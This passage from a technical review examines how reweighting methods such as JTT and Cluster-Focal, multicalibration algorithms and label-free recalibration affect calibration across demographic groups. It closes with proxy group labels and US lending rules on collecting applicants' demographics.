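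On the bird photographs, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds photographed on land. That group made up only 19% of the error set, but this was 16 times its share of the training data. JTT correctly classified 86.7% of the worst-off group in the test data, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female, JTT reached 81.1% and ordinary training 47.2%.

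Those results depend on using group labels for tuning. When the researchers chose JTT's settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of ordinary training tuned with group labels. The worst-group accuracy of a related form of DRO also fell on CelebA, from 64.4% to 36.1%. JTT needs few of these labels, though. Its worst-group accuracy on the birds did not change when the researchers tuned it on a tenth of the validation set (119 photographs).

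### What the weights do to a probability

JTT's second stage can distort a calibrated score. Suppose 100 people look alike to the model, 20 of them have the outcome, and the first model gives them all the correct score of 0.2. It therefore predicts "no" for everyone and misses the 20 positives. If each missed positive now counts five times, the final model trains on the equivalent of 100 positives and 80 negatives, and the score that minimises its loss is 100/180, or 0.56.

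The same arithmetic gives the score for other true rates. Where the first model predicts "yes", it is wrong about the people without the outcome, so they get the extra weight.

| True rate | First model's prediction | Weight if the outcome happens | Weight if it does not | Score after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | No | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | No | 5 | 1 | 0.77 |
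| 0.60 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 0.79 |

The scores are wrong and out of order, since people with a true rate of 0.2 score higher than people with a true rate of 0.8. The misordering damages sufficiency as well as calibration, because people who score 0.21 can now have a true rate of either 0.05 or 0.57. If nine in ten people with that score in group 1 have the lower rate, but only half in group 2 do, the groups' outcome rates at that score are 0.10 and 0.31. A single conversion table for everyone can't repair this, because it gives both groups the same corrected value for that score.

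Weights that depend only on the outcome do less harm. If every positive counts five times, whatever the first model predicted, the scores are too high but stay in the right order. Each score still corresponds to one true rate, so a single table can correct the scores for all groups. ARL's weights on Adult were partly of this kind. Weights that depend only on a person's features do not change the ideal score, because they multiply positives and negatives with the same features equally.

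The calculation assumes a flexible model and plenty of data, and it matters most where outcomes are uncertain. In a clear photograph, a bird's shape shows whether it is a waterbird, so the true rate is close to 0 or 1. A fivefold weight moves a rate of 0.99 only to 0.95. Risk scores for disease, default or reoffending mostly involve rates in between. This may be why reweighting looks so good on photographs, but those results give little reason to expect it to work as well for risk scores.

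### Why the focal loss does not aim at the true probability

Cluster-Focal combines weighting with the focal loss, which its designers first used for problems where one class is rare. If a is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, the loss is

(1 − a)^γ × (−ln a),

where γ is a number chosen in advance. When γ is 0, this is the ordinary logistic loss. When γ is 3, the extra factor is 0.001 for a case with a = 0.9 and 0.125 for one with a = 0.5, so confident correct predictions hardly count. The focal loss is therefore another way of giving more weight to hard examples.

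Focal loss is lowest at a score between the true probability and one half. Take 100 similar people, of whom 80 have the outcome, with γ = 3. Scoring them all 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.166, mostly from the 20 people without the outcome. Scoring them all 0.59 gives 0.066, which is close to the minimum. A true rate of 0.95 becomes a score of about 0.69, and rates below one half are raised in the same way.

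Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that this happens for every γ above 0. Whenever the ideal score for the most likely class is between 0.5 and 1, it is lower than the true probability. With three or more classes, it can also be too high if no class has a high score. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the most likely class stays the same, and they also give a formula that recovers the true probabilities. With two classes, the distortion is the same for everyone with the same true probability, so the focal loss alone would not separate the curves of groups whose scores were otherwise accurate.

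Yet Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that networks trained with the focal loss were much better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary loss. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual explanation, that minimising the focal loss also favours predictions that spread probability over several answers, which counters overconfidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues reconcile this with their theorem by noting that deep networks tend to be overconfident, while the focal loss biases predictions towards underconfidence. The method therefore uses one error to offset another, and nothing ensures that the two are equal in every demographic group.

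### How Cluster-Focal works

Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness*, wanted to reduce calibration error in the worst-off group of patients without group labels in training. Cluster-Focal has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way. For each training case, compute the gap between the model's confidence and 1 if its prediction was right, or 0 if it was wrong.
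2. Sort the cases into four clusters with similar gaps, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Train a new model on the focal loss with γ = 3, averaged first within each cluster and then across the four.

At a confidence of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 for a correct prediction and 0.9 for a wrong one. At 0.6, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap is the distance between the score and the outcome.

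Calibration is a property of a group of people, so a large gap in a single case does not show poor calibration, although Shui and colleagues describe such cases as poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong about one in ten of the people for whom its confidence is 0.9, and each of those errors has a gap of 0.9. The cluster with the largest gaps therefore contains confident errors of every kind, including those due to chance, and resembles JTT's error set.

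The third step gives each cluster a quarter of the total weight, whatever its size. If the confident errors make up 5% of the data and another cluster makes up 50%, each confident error counts ten times as much as a case in the larger cluster. The clusters depend on people's outcomes, so this weighting can distort probabilities in the same way as JTT's. In the earlier example, giving the missed positives five times the weight turned a true rate of 0.2 into a score of 0.56, and the focal loss would lower that only to about 0.52.

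### The comparison on skin lesions and multiple sclerosis

Shui and colleagues tested the method on two medical datasets. HAM10000 contains 10,000 photographs of skin lesions of seven types, and they kept a tenth for testing. The other dataset contains brain scans of 602 patients with multiple sclerosis, 30% of whom they kept for testing. The task there is to predict whether new lesions will appear within two years. They compared Cluster-Focal with ordinary training, EIIL, ARL and JTT, and averaged each method's results over five runs.

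For each method, the table gives the higher of the two groups' calibration errors, measured by equal-count ECE (Q-ECE), and the lower of their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were right. The age groups split at 60 for the skin data and at 50 for the multiple sclerosis (MS) data.

| Method | Skin, by age | Skin, by sex | MS, by age | MS, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
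| Ordinary training | 0.204 / 0.654 | 0.130 / 0.629 | 0.300 / 0.604 | 0.177 / 0.770 |
| EIIL | 0.179 / 0.656 | 0.143 / 0.621 | 0.212 / 0.542 | 0.162 / 0.728 |
| ARL | 0.202 / 0.653 | 0.142 / 0.620 | 0.277 / 0.596 | 0.208 / 0.750 |
| JTT | 0.204 / 0.675 | 0.108 / 0.651 | 0.367 / 0.593 | 0.248 / 0.749 |
| Cluster-Focal | 0.072 / 0.677 | 0.056 / 0.630 | 0.129 / 0.631 | 0.080 / 0.749 |

Cluster-Focal has the lowest calibration error in every column, with little or no loss in F1. For sex, Shui and colleagues summarise the result as a calibration improvement of around 8 points on multiple sclerosis and 4 points on skin lesions, each with a 2-point loss in performance. Their detailed results are better, with calibration improving by about 10 points on multiple sclerosis with a 2-point loss, and by 7 points on skin lesions with no loss.

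ARL and JTT did not reliably improve on ordinary training. On multiple sclerosis, JTT raised the worst group's calibration error for both age and sex, and ARL raised it for sex, which is consistent with the reweighting calculation. In plots of accuracy against confidence for the older patients, EIIL, ARL and JTT all had large calibration errors, and ARL was overconfident in most of its predictions. Cluster-Focal's curve was much closer to the diagonal.

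On multiple sclerosis, men and women had the same Q-ECE under ordinary training, 0.177, and Cluster-Focal reduced it to 0.080 for men and 0.076 for women. This result is less relevant to sufficiency than it looks, because two groups can have the same large error and still have matching calibration curves. Recalibrating the ordinary model on held-out patients might have removed such an error without retraining, but Shui and colleagues did not compare Cluster-Focal with this approach.

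They also divided patients by features of the scan, including whether they already had gadolinium-enhancing lesions, which usually predict new ones. Cluster-Focal lowered Q-ECE from 0.239 to 0.076 for patients without these lesions, but raised it from 0.124 to 0.202 for patients with them. The gap between the two groups hardly changed in size, but patients with the lesions now had the larger error. Predictions for these patients were already very good, with an F1 of 0.912, so the focal loss probably made the model underconfident about them.

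### Which part does the work

Shui and colleagues also trained versions with parts replaced. Two of these used the true age or sex groups in place of the clusters, which requires group labels in training. GroupDRO replaced the focal loss in two versions. The table shows the higher of the two groups' Q-ECE on the multiple-sclerosis data.

| Version | By age | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.300 | 0.177 |
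| Focal loss without clusters | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| Clusters with the ordinary loss | 0.263 | 0.208 |
| Clusters with GroupDRO | 0.301 | 0.220 |
| True groups with the focal loss | 0.165 | 0.107 |
| True groups with GroupDRO | 0.237 | 0.200 |
| Cluster-Focal | 0.129 | 0.080 |

The focal loss alone accounts for roughly three-fifths of the improvement, without any attempt to find groups. Using the clusters with the ordinary loss helped slightly for age and did harm for sex. Shui and colleagues conclude that both stages are necessary, but the evidence for the clusters is weak. Judging by the reported spread over the five runs, Cluster-Focal's advantage over the plain focal loss and over the focal loss with true groups is less than two standard errors in each case, so these results don't show that inferred clusters are better than real group labels.

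GroupDRO with the true groups gave the best F1 for older patients, 0.650, but their Q-ECE was still 0.237. Even when training used the true group labels, good predictive performance for the worst-off group did not come with good calibration.

### What these test sets can show

The test set is 30 per cent of 602 patients, or about 180 people. With ten bins and confidences spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model would show a Q-ECE of about 0.07 on that many people from sampling noise alone, about the same as Cluster-Focal's 0.071 for all patients together. On a group of 45 patients, it would show about 0.15, which is higher than the 0.129 measured for the older patients. Noise can't explain a fall from 0.300 to 0.129, so the large improvements over ordinary training are probably real. But the test can't rank methods whose errors are all close to these noise levels. Dominique and colleagues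 note that most methods that guarantee calibration across many subgroups need at least tens of thousands of cases.

Q-ECE here also measures the calibration of the model's confidence, and two groups can both have a confidence error of zero while their calibration curves are far apart. Even a reliable fall in Q-ECE would show only that the model's confidence had become more accurate in each group. To show that the curves had moved closer together, Shui and colleagues would have needed to plot the rate of new lesions against the predicted risk for each group. They could have done this with the same predictions, at least for the yes-or-no task.

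A smaller uncertainty is whether group results influenced any choice of settings, which the researchers do not state. They used the same number of clusters and the same γ on both datasets, and they describe cross-validation for the multiple-sclerosis task.

### Work since Cluster-Focal

Later methods for weighting hard examples have mostly aimed to improve accuracy. *ClusterFix* (Capitani, Bolelli and colleagues, 2024) clusters images by features learned without labels and gives more weight to clusters with a high average loss. It clusters each class separately, so the weights still depend on the outcome, and it evaluates the result by average and worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example by how well it fits a reference distribution. It also aims at worst-group accuracy, and uses group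 labels in the validation data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tabulates which earlier methods use group labels for training and which for validation. It finds that some use part of the labelled validation set to fit the model or its weights, not just for tuning, so methods described as using "no group labels in training" can still use them to fit the model.

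The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures that researchers report for each method. Most are accuracy and differences in decision rates or error rates between groups. For ARL, it lists only AUROC.

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) does aim at calibration by group without group labels, using a method other than reweighting. Its models estimate the probability that two photographs show the same person. If the estimate were exactly the true probability given the inputs, it would be calibrated for every group that the inputs identify, by the same reasoning as in the excess-risk theorem. The paper warns that a fitted model has no such guarantee. The model's inputs reduce two detailed numerical descriptions of the faces to their midpoint and their similarity, which may lose the information that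 identifies the group.

The most direct recent test of whether robust training makes a model's uncertainty reliable used prediction sets rather than calibration curves. A prediction set lists the answers a model considers plausible, and a threshold on the model's scores determines the list's length. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) set the threshold so that the list should contain the right answer 90% of the time. In one setting, an ordinary model's lists contained the right answer for 89% of all the bird photographs but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land.

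Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's figure by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining. The choice among five training methods changed that figure by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds but by as much as 35.8 points with one shared threshold, so training still matters a great deal to a developer who can't set thresholds by group. In one setting, retraining a model's last layer on group-balanced data reached 85.0% with a shared threshold, while ordinary training reached 85.4% with separate ones. Both approaches used group labels, the first in training and the second in setting the thresholds.

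## Can a trained model be recalibrated without group labels?

Recalibration converts a trained model's scores without changing the model. It needs data on people with known outcomes, preferably people the model was not trained on. The simplest methods apply the same conversion to everyone, which removes errors that all groups share but can't bring different groups' calibration curves together. Other methods let the conversion depend on a person's characteristics as well as their score. Some of these never use group labels, but they can only help groups that can be identified from the model's inputs, and they need a lot of data.

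### One conversion for everyone

Platt scaling multiplies the model's raw score by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Isotonic regression is more flexible and finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the score rises. None of the three uses group labels.

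In the earlier example, 400 people have a score of 0.55, and their groups have outcome rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Any single conversion leaves the sufficiency gap at 0.075. Isotonic regression can change the gap a little by putting neighbouring scores on the same step, but it has no information about which group each person belongs to.

### Calibration within many groups at once

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and be very numerous. They worried about a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repayment, which is calibrated but fails the members who are well able to repay.

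A score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group in the collection and every score v, the average true probability among members who score v is within α of v. The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because some scores will have too few people to check. If two groups in the collection meet the condition, their calibration curves differ by at most 2α outside the exempted scores.

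The collection of groups must be limited, because calibration within every conceivable group would require perfect predictions. Any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group, for instance one drawn from the people it gets wrong.

### The correction loop

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeats one simple repair:

1. Start from the trained model's scores, or from one half for everyone.
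2. Divide the scores into ranges of width λ. For each group in the collection and each range, find the members whose scores fall in that range, and skip them if they are too small a part of the group.
3. Compare their mean score with their outcome rate. If the two differ by more than α, shift all their scores by the difference.
4. Go through the collection again until a full pass finds nothing to correct, then give everyone in a range that range's average score.

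In the earlier example of 800 hospital patients, suppose group 2 is the patients over 65, age is among the model's inputs, and α and λ are both 0.1. In the range from 0.4 to 0.5, the 50 older patients have a mean score of 0.45 and an outcome rate of 0.30, so the algorithm subtracts 0.15 from their scores. In the top range, their mean score is 0.75 and their outcome rate is 0.64, so it subtracts 0.11. The other differences between mean score and outcome rate are at most 0.05, so it leaves those scores unchanged. Group 2's ECE falls from 0.085 to about 0.02, while group 1's stays at 0.025.

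When groups overlap, correcting one calibration error can expose another. Suppose 200 people all score 0.5, and the groups to calibrate are older people and women.

| 50 people of each type | True rate | After correcting older people | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Younger women | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Older men | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Younger men | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

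At the start, women appear calibrated because their score and average rate are both 0.5. Older people have an average rate of 0.4, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.4. Women now have scores of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on age, and both are wrong. If the tolerance is below 0.1, the algorithm moves older women to 0.3 and younger women to 0.7. The older people still at 0.4 are then all men, whose rate is 0.5, so the algorithm moves them back to 0.5. All four types end with the right score, although the collection named only two groups.

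The loop must end because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Shifting the scores of a share q of the population by δ lowers the average squared distance by qδ², if the algorithm uses the exact outcome rate. In the example, the distance falls from 0.02 to 0.015, 0.0125, 0.0025 and finally 0. The distance can't go below zero, and the algorithm skips small errors and small sets of people, so it can make only a limited number of corrections.

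For the same reason, multicalibration is compatible with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that recalibrating a model in this way raises its average squared error by less than 6α, where α is the tolerance. At α = 0.1, this bound offers no protection because it allows an increase of 0.6, and scoring everyone 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. The bound becomes useful at around α = 0.01.

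### In what sense the loop is label-free

The algorithm has to check whether each person belongs to each group in the collection, both when it fits the corrections and when it scores someone new. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore define each group by a function of the person's recorded data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

The loop uses group labels if race is an input and the collection includes racial groups. It can also run on a collection that names no demographic group, such as every small decision tree over the inputs of a model that never sees race. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as an advantage, since singling people out by a protected attribute can be illegal. A racial group then benefits only if some function in the collection picks out its members, or nearly does. A guess at race from a name or address is one such function. If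 two groups have identical inputs but rates of 0.6 and 0.4, no function of the inputs can separate them, and the loop leaves a calibration gap of 0.1 in each group.

Searching a large collection is slow because the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Instead, one can train a model to predict the current errors from the inputs and use any pattern it finds as the next correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this works if the model can reliably find a pattern when one exists, and that multicalibration is in general no easier than that learning problem.

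### Multiaccuracy, and the cost in data

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires only that each group's overall mean score be close to its outcome rate. The algorithm is the same loop without splitting scores into ranges, so it shifts all of a group's scores at once.

Multiaccuracy can leave the distance between two calibration curves unchanged. In the hospital example, the older patients' mean score is 0.375 and their outcome rate is 0.33, so a multiaccurate correction subtracts 0.045 from all their scores. This brings their average error to zero, but scores in the lowest range, which were already 0.04 too low, are now 0.085 too low, and the group's ECE is still exactly 0.085.

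It needs far less data, though. Ignoring constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the following numbers of people with known outcomes are enough, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population:

- 1/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy
- 1/(α⁴ λ^1.5 γ^1.5) for multicalibration

With α and λ at 0.1, the factor 1/(α⁴ λ^1.5) alone is about 316,000. If the smallest group is a tenth of the population, the full figure is 10 million samples, compared with 1,000 for multiaccuracy. These sample sizes are enough in the worst case, and a real problem may need far fewer.

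The algorithm needs a lot of data partly because it chooses what to check next based on data it has already seen. Each correction moves people into new score ranges, and the model will look better calibrated on a sample that has already guided the corrections than it is on the population. Taking a fresh sample for every correction would require even more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any one person's data can affect the results, so the algorithm can safely reuse the same sample.

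### What 45,000 runs found

Hansen and colleagues tested whether the loop is worth running. They did more than 45,000 runs with different settings, using the loop and a newer family of algorithms that treats multicalibration as a game between two players. The runs covered five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and every group made up at least 0.5% of its dataset. They compared the results with ordinary training, both alone and followed by Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

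The table gives some of their results for worst-group calibration error, measured by smECE. The first five rows come from MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with 11,079 records, where the task is to predict frequent medical visits.

| Model | Ordinary training | Correction loop | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
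| Random forest, MEPS | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression, MEPS | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree, MEPS | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, recalibration mostly changed worst-group calibration little for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered these models' worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07. Models with poorly calibrated scores, such as decision trees and naive Bayes, gained more from multicalibration, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. The conclusions were much the same for a second set of groups.

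Gains were more common with large models. The correction loop lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments on text and images, including a drop from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that looks for tumours in tissue images. Isotonic regression, which has no settings of its own to tune, helped in four of the six and beat both multicalibration methods on the toxic comments. Much of its gain there probably came from reducing error that all groups shared, since the overall ECE fell from 0.021 to 0.002.

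The correction loop has the same result, 0.104, for every model on MEPS. Hansen and colleagues tried setting aside up to 100% of the training data for recalibration, and at 100% the loop starts from a score of one half for everyone. That setting evidently did best on the validation data each time, so the final scores depended only on group membership, not on the trained model. They were right for 83.5% of people, while predicting "no" for everyone would be right for about 83%. On ACS Income, a census dataset of nearly 200,000 people, the same choice cut the neural network's accuracy from 81% to 62%. A developer who picks settings by worst-group calibration alone can end up with scores that are calibrated but nearly useless.

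Sampling noise may also hide real differences. The smallest MEPS group has about 140 people in the test set, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.08 on a group that size if its scores were spread evenly. The error from noise is lower here because MEPS scores cluster near zero and smECE smooths out some noise, but it still leaves little room to measure an improvement on 0.083.

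### Were the group attributes among the inputs?

For the tabular data, Hansen and colleagues mostly defined groups by features or pairs of features in each record, and the ACS Income inputs include race, gender and age. The models that matched their calibration curves across groups without extra correction therefore had access to each person's group. Their results agree with the excess-risk theorem but are weak evidence about a model that never receives race.

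The image and text experiments are closer to that case. The image groups came from separate records, such as which hospital supplied a tissue sample, and the network received only the picture. For the toxic comments, human annotators recorded which identities a comment mentioned. This may be one reason ordinary training left larger errors there.

Both multicalibration methods used group labels to fit the corrections, to choose the settings by worst-group error on validation data, and to evaluate the result. Isotonic regression is the only recalibration method in the table that can be fitted without group labels, but Hansen and colleagues still used them to tune and evaluate it, because they chose every method's settings, including how much data to hold back for recalibration, by worst-group error. It is also the only recalibration method in the table that can't separate two groups with the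 same score.

### Why large networks might do this on their own

The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers only models that predict nearly as well as the best possible score. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They ask whether a network with n nodes, trained only to minimise squared loss, will be calibrated on every group that a smaller network with k nodes can pick out from a person's inputs and score.

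Suppose the larger network's error on one of these groups, weighted by the group's share of the population, is more than γ. Attaching the k-node network to identify the group and shift the group's scores would then lower the average loss by more than γ². The corrected network has about n + k nodes, so either the original network was not the best of its size, or the best loss drops by more than γ² when networks grow by k nodes.

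The second possibility is rare. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow, and it lies between 0 and 1, so it can drop by γ² within k nodes only a limited number of times. Błasiok and colleagues show that at most (k + 2)/γ² network sizes are exceptions. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss is multicalibrated to within γ, even if its predictions are far from the true probabilities.

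For groups that 10 nodes can identify, at most 1,200 sizes are exceptions when γ is 0.1. But if a group makes up a tenth of the population, an overall error of 0.1 allows an average error of 1 inside the group, so the bound guarantees nothing there. Holding the group's average error to 0.1 requires a γ of 0.01, and up to 120,000 sizes could then be exceptions.

The theorem concerns the lowest loss over the whole population, so it assumes unlimited data and ignores how training finds the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee that neural networks are automatically fair. The theorem also covers only groups that the network can compute from its inputs. Hansen and colleagues suggest that their image and text models could be improved because parts of those networks did not identify the groups of interest.

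### Newer algorithms and sample sizes

The original loop sorts scores into ranges. Wide ranges blur the scores, narrow ones hold too few people, and the algorithm rounds again at every step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loop with a single fit of many small decision trees, each with two levels of splits, that correct the model's scores. A tree can split on the score and then on a group, so it can make the same kind of correction as the loop without fixed ranges. If a second fit would hardly lower the loss further, the result is provably close to multicalibrated, and Jin and colleagues report that this condition held on all their datasets.

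Jin and colleagues' method matched or beat older multicalibration algorithms on census data, photographs of faces and skin lesions, and online comments. They also found that ordinary training was often not enough for multicalibration, which seems to conflict with Hansen and colleagues' findings. The tests differ, though, because on the tabular data Jin and colleagues used linear models and about 50 groups per task. Their trees take group membership as an input, so the method is label-free only if the groups are functions of inputs the model already has.

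Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse a method better suited to use without group labels. Each round trains a model on the original inputs plus the current score, and the model's output becomes the next score. Training stops when the loss stops falling, and rounding happens once, at the end.

The guarantee depends on the models used in each round. If they can only add a function of the inputs to the score, the result is multiaccurate. If they can also confine the change to a range of scores, the result is multicalibrated with respect to the same functions. The final rounding is necessary because without it, tiny differences between scores can make the exact calibration error very large, as in the earlier example of 0.749 and 0.751.

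Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the test set by Hansen and colleagues applies to all methods of this kind. The original model can't learn from data held back for recalibration, so the correction has to help more than training on those data would have. They also don't claim that avoiding repeated rounding saves data, because the more flexible models in each round need more of it.

Let ε be the error summed over all scores, each weighted by the share of people who receive it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reports that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration over a finite collection of groups, a limit that other researchers established earlier in 2026. Older algorithms that search a large collection by training models need 1/ε⁷ or more examples. Okoroafor gives an algorithm of this type that needs only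 1/ε³, multiplied by a measure of the collection's complexity.

At ε = 0.1, ignoring that complexity, the number of examples needed falls from 10 million to 1,000. But as with the large networks, ε is the error over the whole population. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 within a group that is a tenth of the population requires an ε of about 0.01, which raises 1/ε³ to a million.

Okoroafor also proves that, for some collections of groups, a fast algorithm can learn a multicalibrated score, but no fast algorithm can estimate a given model's multicalibration error even roughly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An auditor with a short list of groups can still easily calculate the error for each group in turn.

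### Recalibrating by cluster

A developer who has no list of groups can look for groups in the data. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) sorts cases into clusters based on how a model represents its inputs, such as the internal activations of an image network or the contribution of each feature to a prediction. It fits a separate recalibration function for each cluster, and a case near several clusters gets a blend of their functions. It also pulls every function towards a common one, so that a small cluster's function can't differ much from it when there is little evidence for the difference.

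How much this helps a demographic group depends on how closely the clusters match it. Suppose again that 400 people have a score of 0.55, and that one cluster holds 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, while the other holds the rest. The first cluster has an outcome rate of 0.59 and the second 0.45. Using each cluster's rate as its new score lowers the sufficiency gap from 0.075 to 0.032. But the 10 members of group 2 in the first cluster now have a score 0.19 too high, up from 0.15. If the clusters are unrelated to the groups, the gap doesn't change.

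On six tabular datasets and some image and text benchmarks, the method matched or improved on strong single conversions in log loss and the Brier score (average squared loss). Both scores are averages over everyone, so they fall when a method better separates high-risk from low-risk people, whether or not the demographic groups' calibration curves move closer together. A case study found clusters that made clinical sense, but these need not match demographic groups.

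### Recalibrating face matches without labels

The best evidence by demographic group comes from face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the two lists are. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* shows that the same similarity can correspond to different chances of a match for different faces. With one network, converting similarity to a match probability in the same way for everyone overestimated the chance that a pair of Asian faces matched and underestimated it for white faces. The paper calls the missing property "group calibration", but defines it as pairs at the same distance matching at the same rate in every group, which is sufficiency.

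The proposed repair estimates the chance of a match from the similarity and the midpoint of the two embeddings. The midpoint indicates what sort of faces are being compared. An exact estimate would be calibrated in every group whose membership these inputs determine, because cases with the same inputs are either all in the group or all outside it.

According to the paper, nothing can restore information that the original network discarded. A correction learned on one population may also fail on another.

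The researchers tested three versions, the simplest of which is a logistic regression. The density version starts from Platt scaling and adds a correction that depends on the midpoint, the similarity and how crowded that region of the embeddings is. They compared all three versions with FairCal, an earlier label-free method that sorts faces into 100 clusters and fits a conversion in each, and with a method that fits a separate conversion for each true demographic group. The table gives the worst group's Brier score, averaged here over three networks.

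| Benchmark | FairCal | Separate conversion per true group | Adaptive, logistic | Adaptive, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, four ethnic groups | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| BFW, groups by ethnicity and gender | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| LFW, groups assigned by a model | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.096 |

The label-free versions had better Brier scores than conversions fitted with true group labels on two of the three benchmarks. This is not strong evidence for sufficiency, because the Brier score also rewards ranking pairs better, and the new versions use information about each face that a conversion for a whole ethnic group ignores. For one network on RFW, the overall ECE was 0.017 for FairCal, 0.016 for the separate conversions, 0.022 for the logistic version and 0.039 for the density version. The density version had the best Brier score of the four but the worst calibration,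 so that advantage came from ranking.

The paper plots calibration curves by ethnic group on RFW, and they lie closer to the diagonal with adaptive calibration than with a single conversion. This is direct evidence of better calibration within groups, but only from one network on one benchmark. Ranking results were also uneven on LFW, where the groups come from guessed attributes. The density version ranked pairs better than Platt scaling in the worst-off gender group but worse in the worst-off ethnic group.

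Another experiment removed most of the African pairs from the recalibration data while keeping the test data fixed. The table gives the Brier score for African pairs.

| Share of African pairs kept | Platt scaling | Adaptive, logistic | Adaptive, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0745 | 0.0659 | 0.0745 |
| 25% | 0.0751 | 0.0698 | 0.0791 |
| 10% | 0.0753 | 0.0732 | 0.0834 |
| 5% | 0.0753 | 0.0771 | 0.0876 |

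Platt scaling hardly changed, because it fits only two numbers, using everyone's data. The adaptive versions got steadily worse, and at 5% both gave African pairs less accurate probabilities than the single conversion did, although they still ranked those pairs better. The methods need no group labels to run, but a developer without labels would not know that a group was this scarce in the recalibration data.

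## What can guessed group labels do?

An organisation without group labels can guess them from data it already holds, such as names and addresses. These guesses, called proxy labels, can show that calibration differs between groups, but their errors often shrink the measured gap and can reverse its direction. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to calculate an upper limit on the true calibration error using only the guesses and their error rate. The limit is useful when the groups are large and the guesses are accurate.

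### Why the labels are missing

Some organisations never collected group labels because they saw no need for them. In US healthcare, the HIPAA Privacy Rule restricts access to them. People also decline to give them. Wang and colleagues mention people who think their gender is irrelevant to a health survey, and job applicants who expect discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). But lenders must ask about some of these characteristics for home loans, and many will have to for small-business loans, where KPMG gives a single compliance date of 1 January 2028. A lender may also ask in order to test its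 own compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer. If the lender will record some of the information from appearance or surname when an applicant doesn't answer, it must disclose that too.

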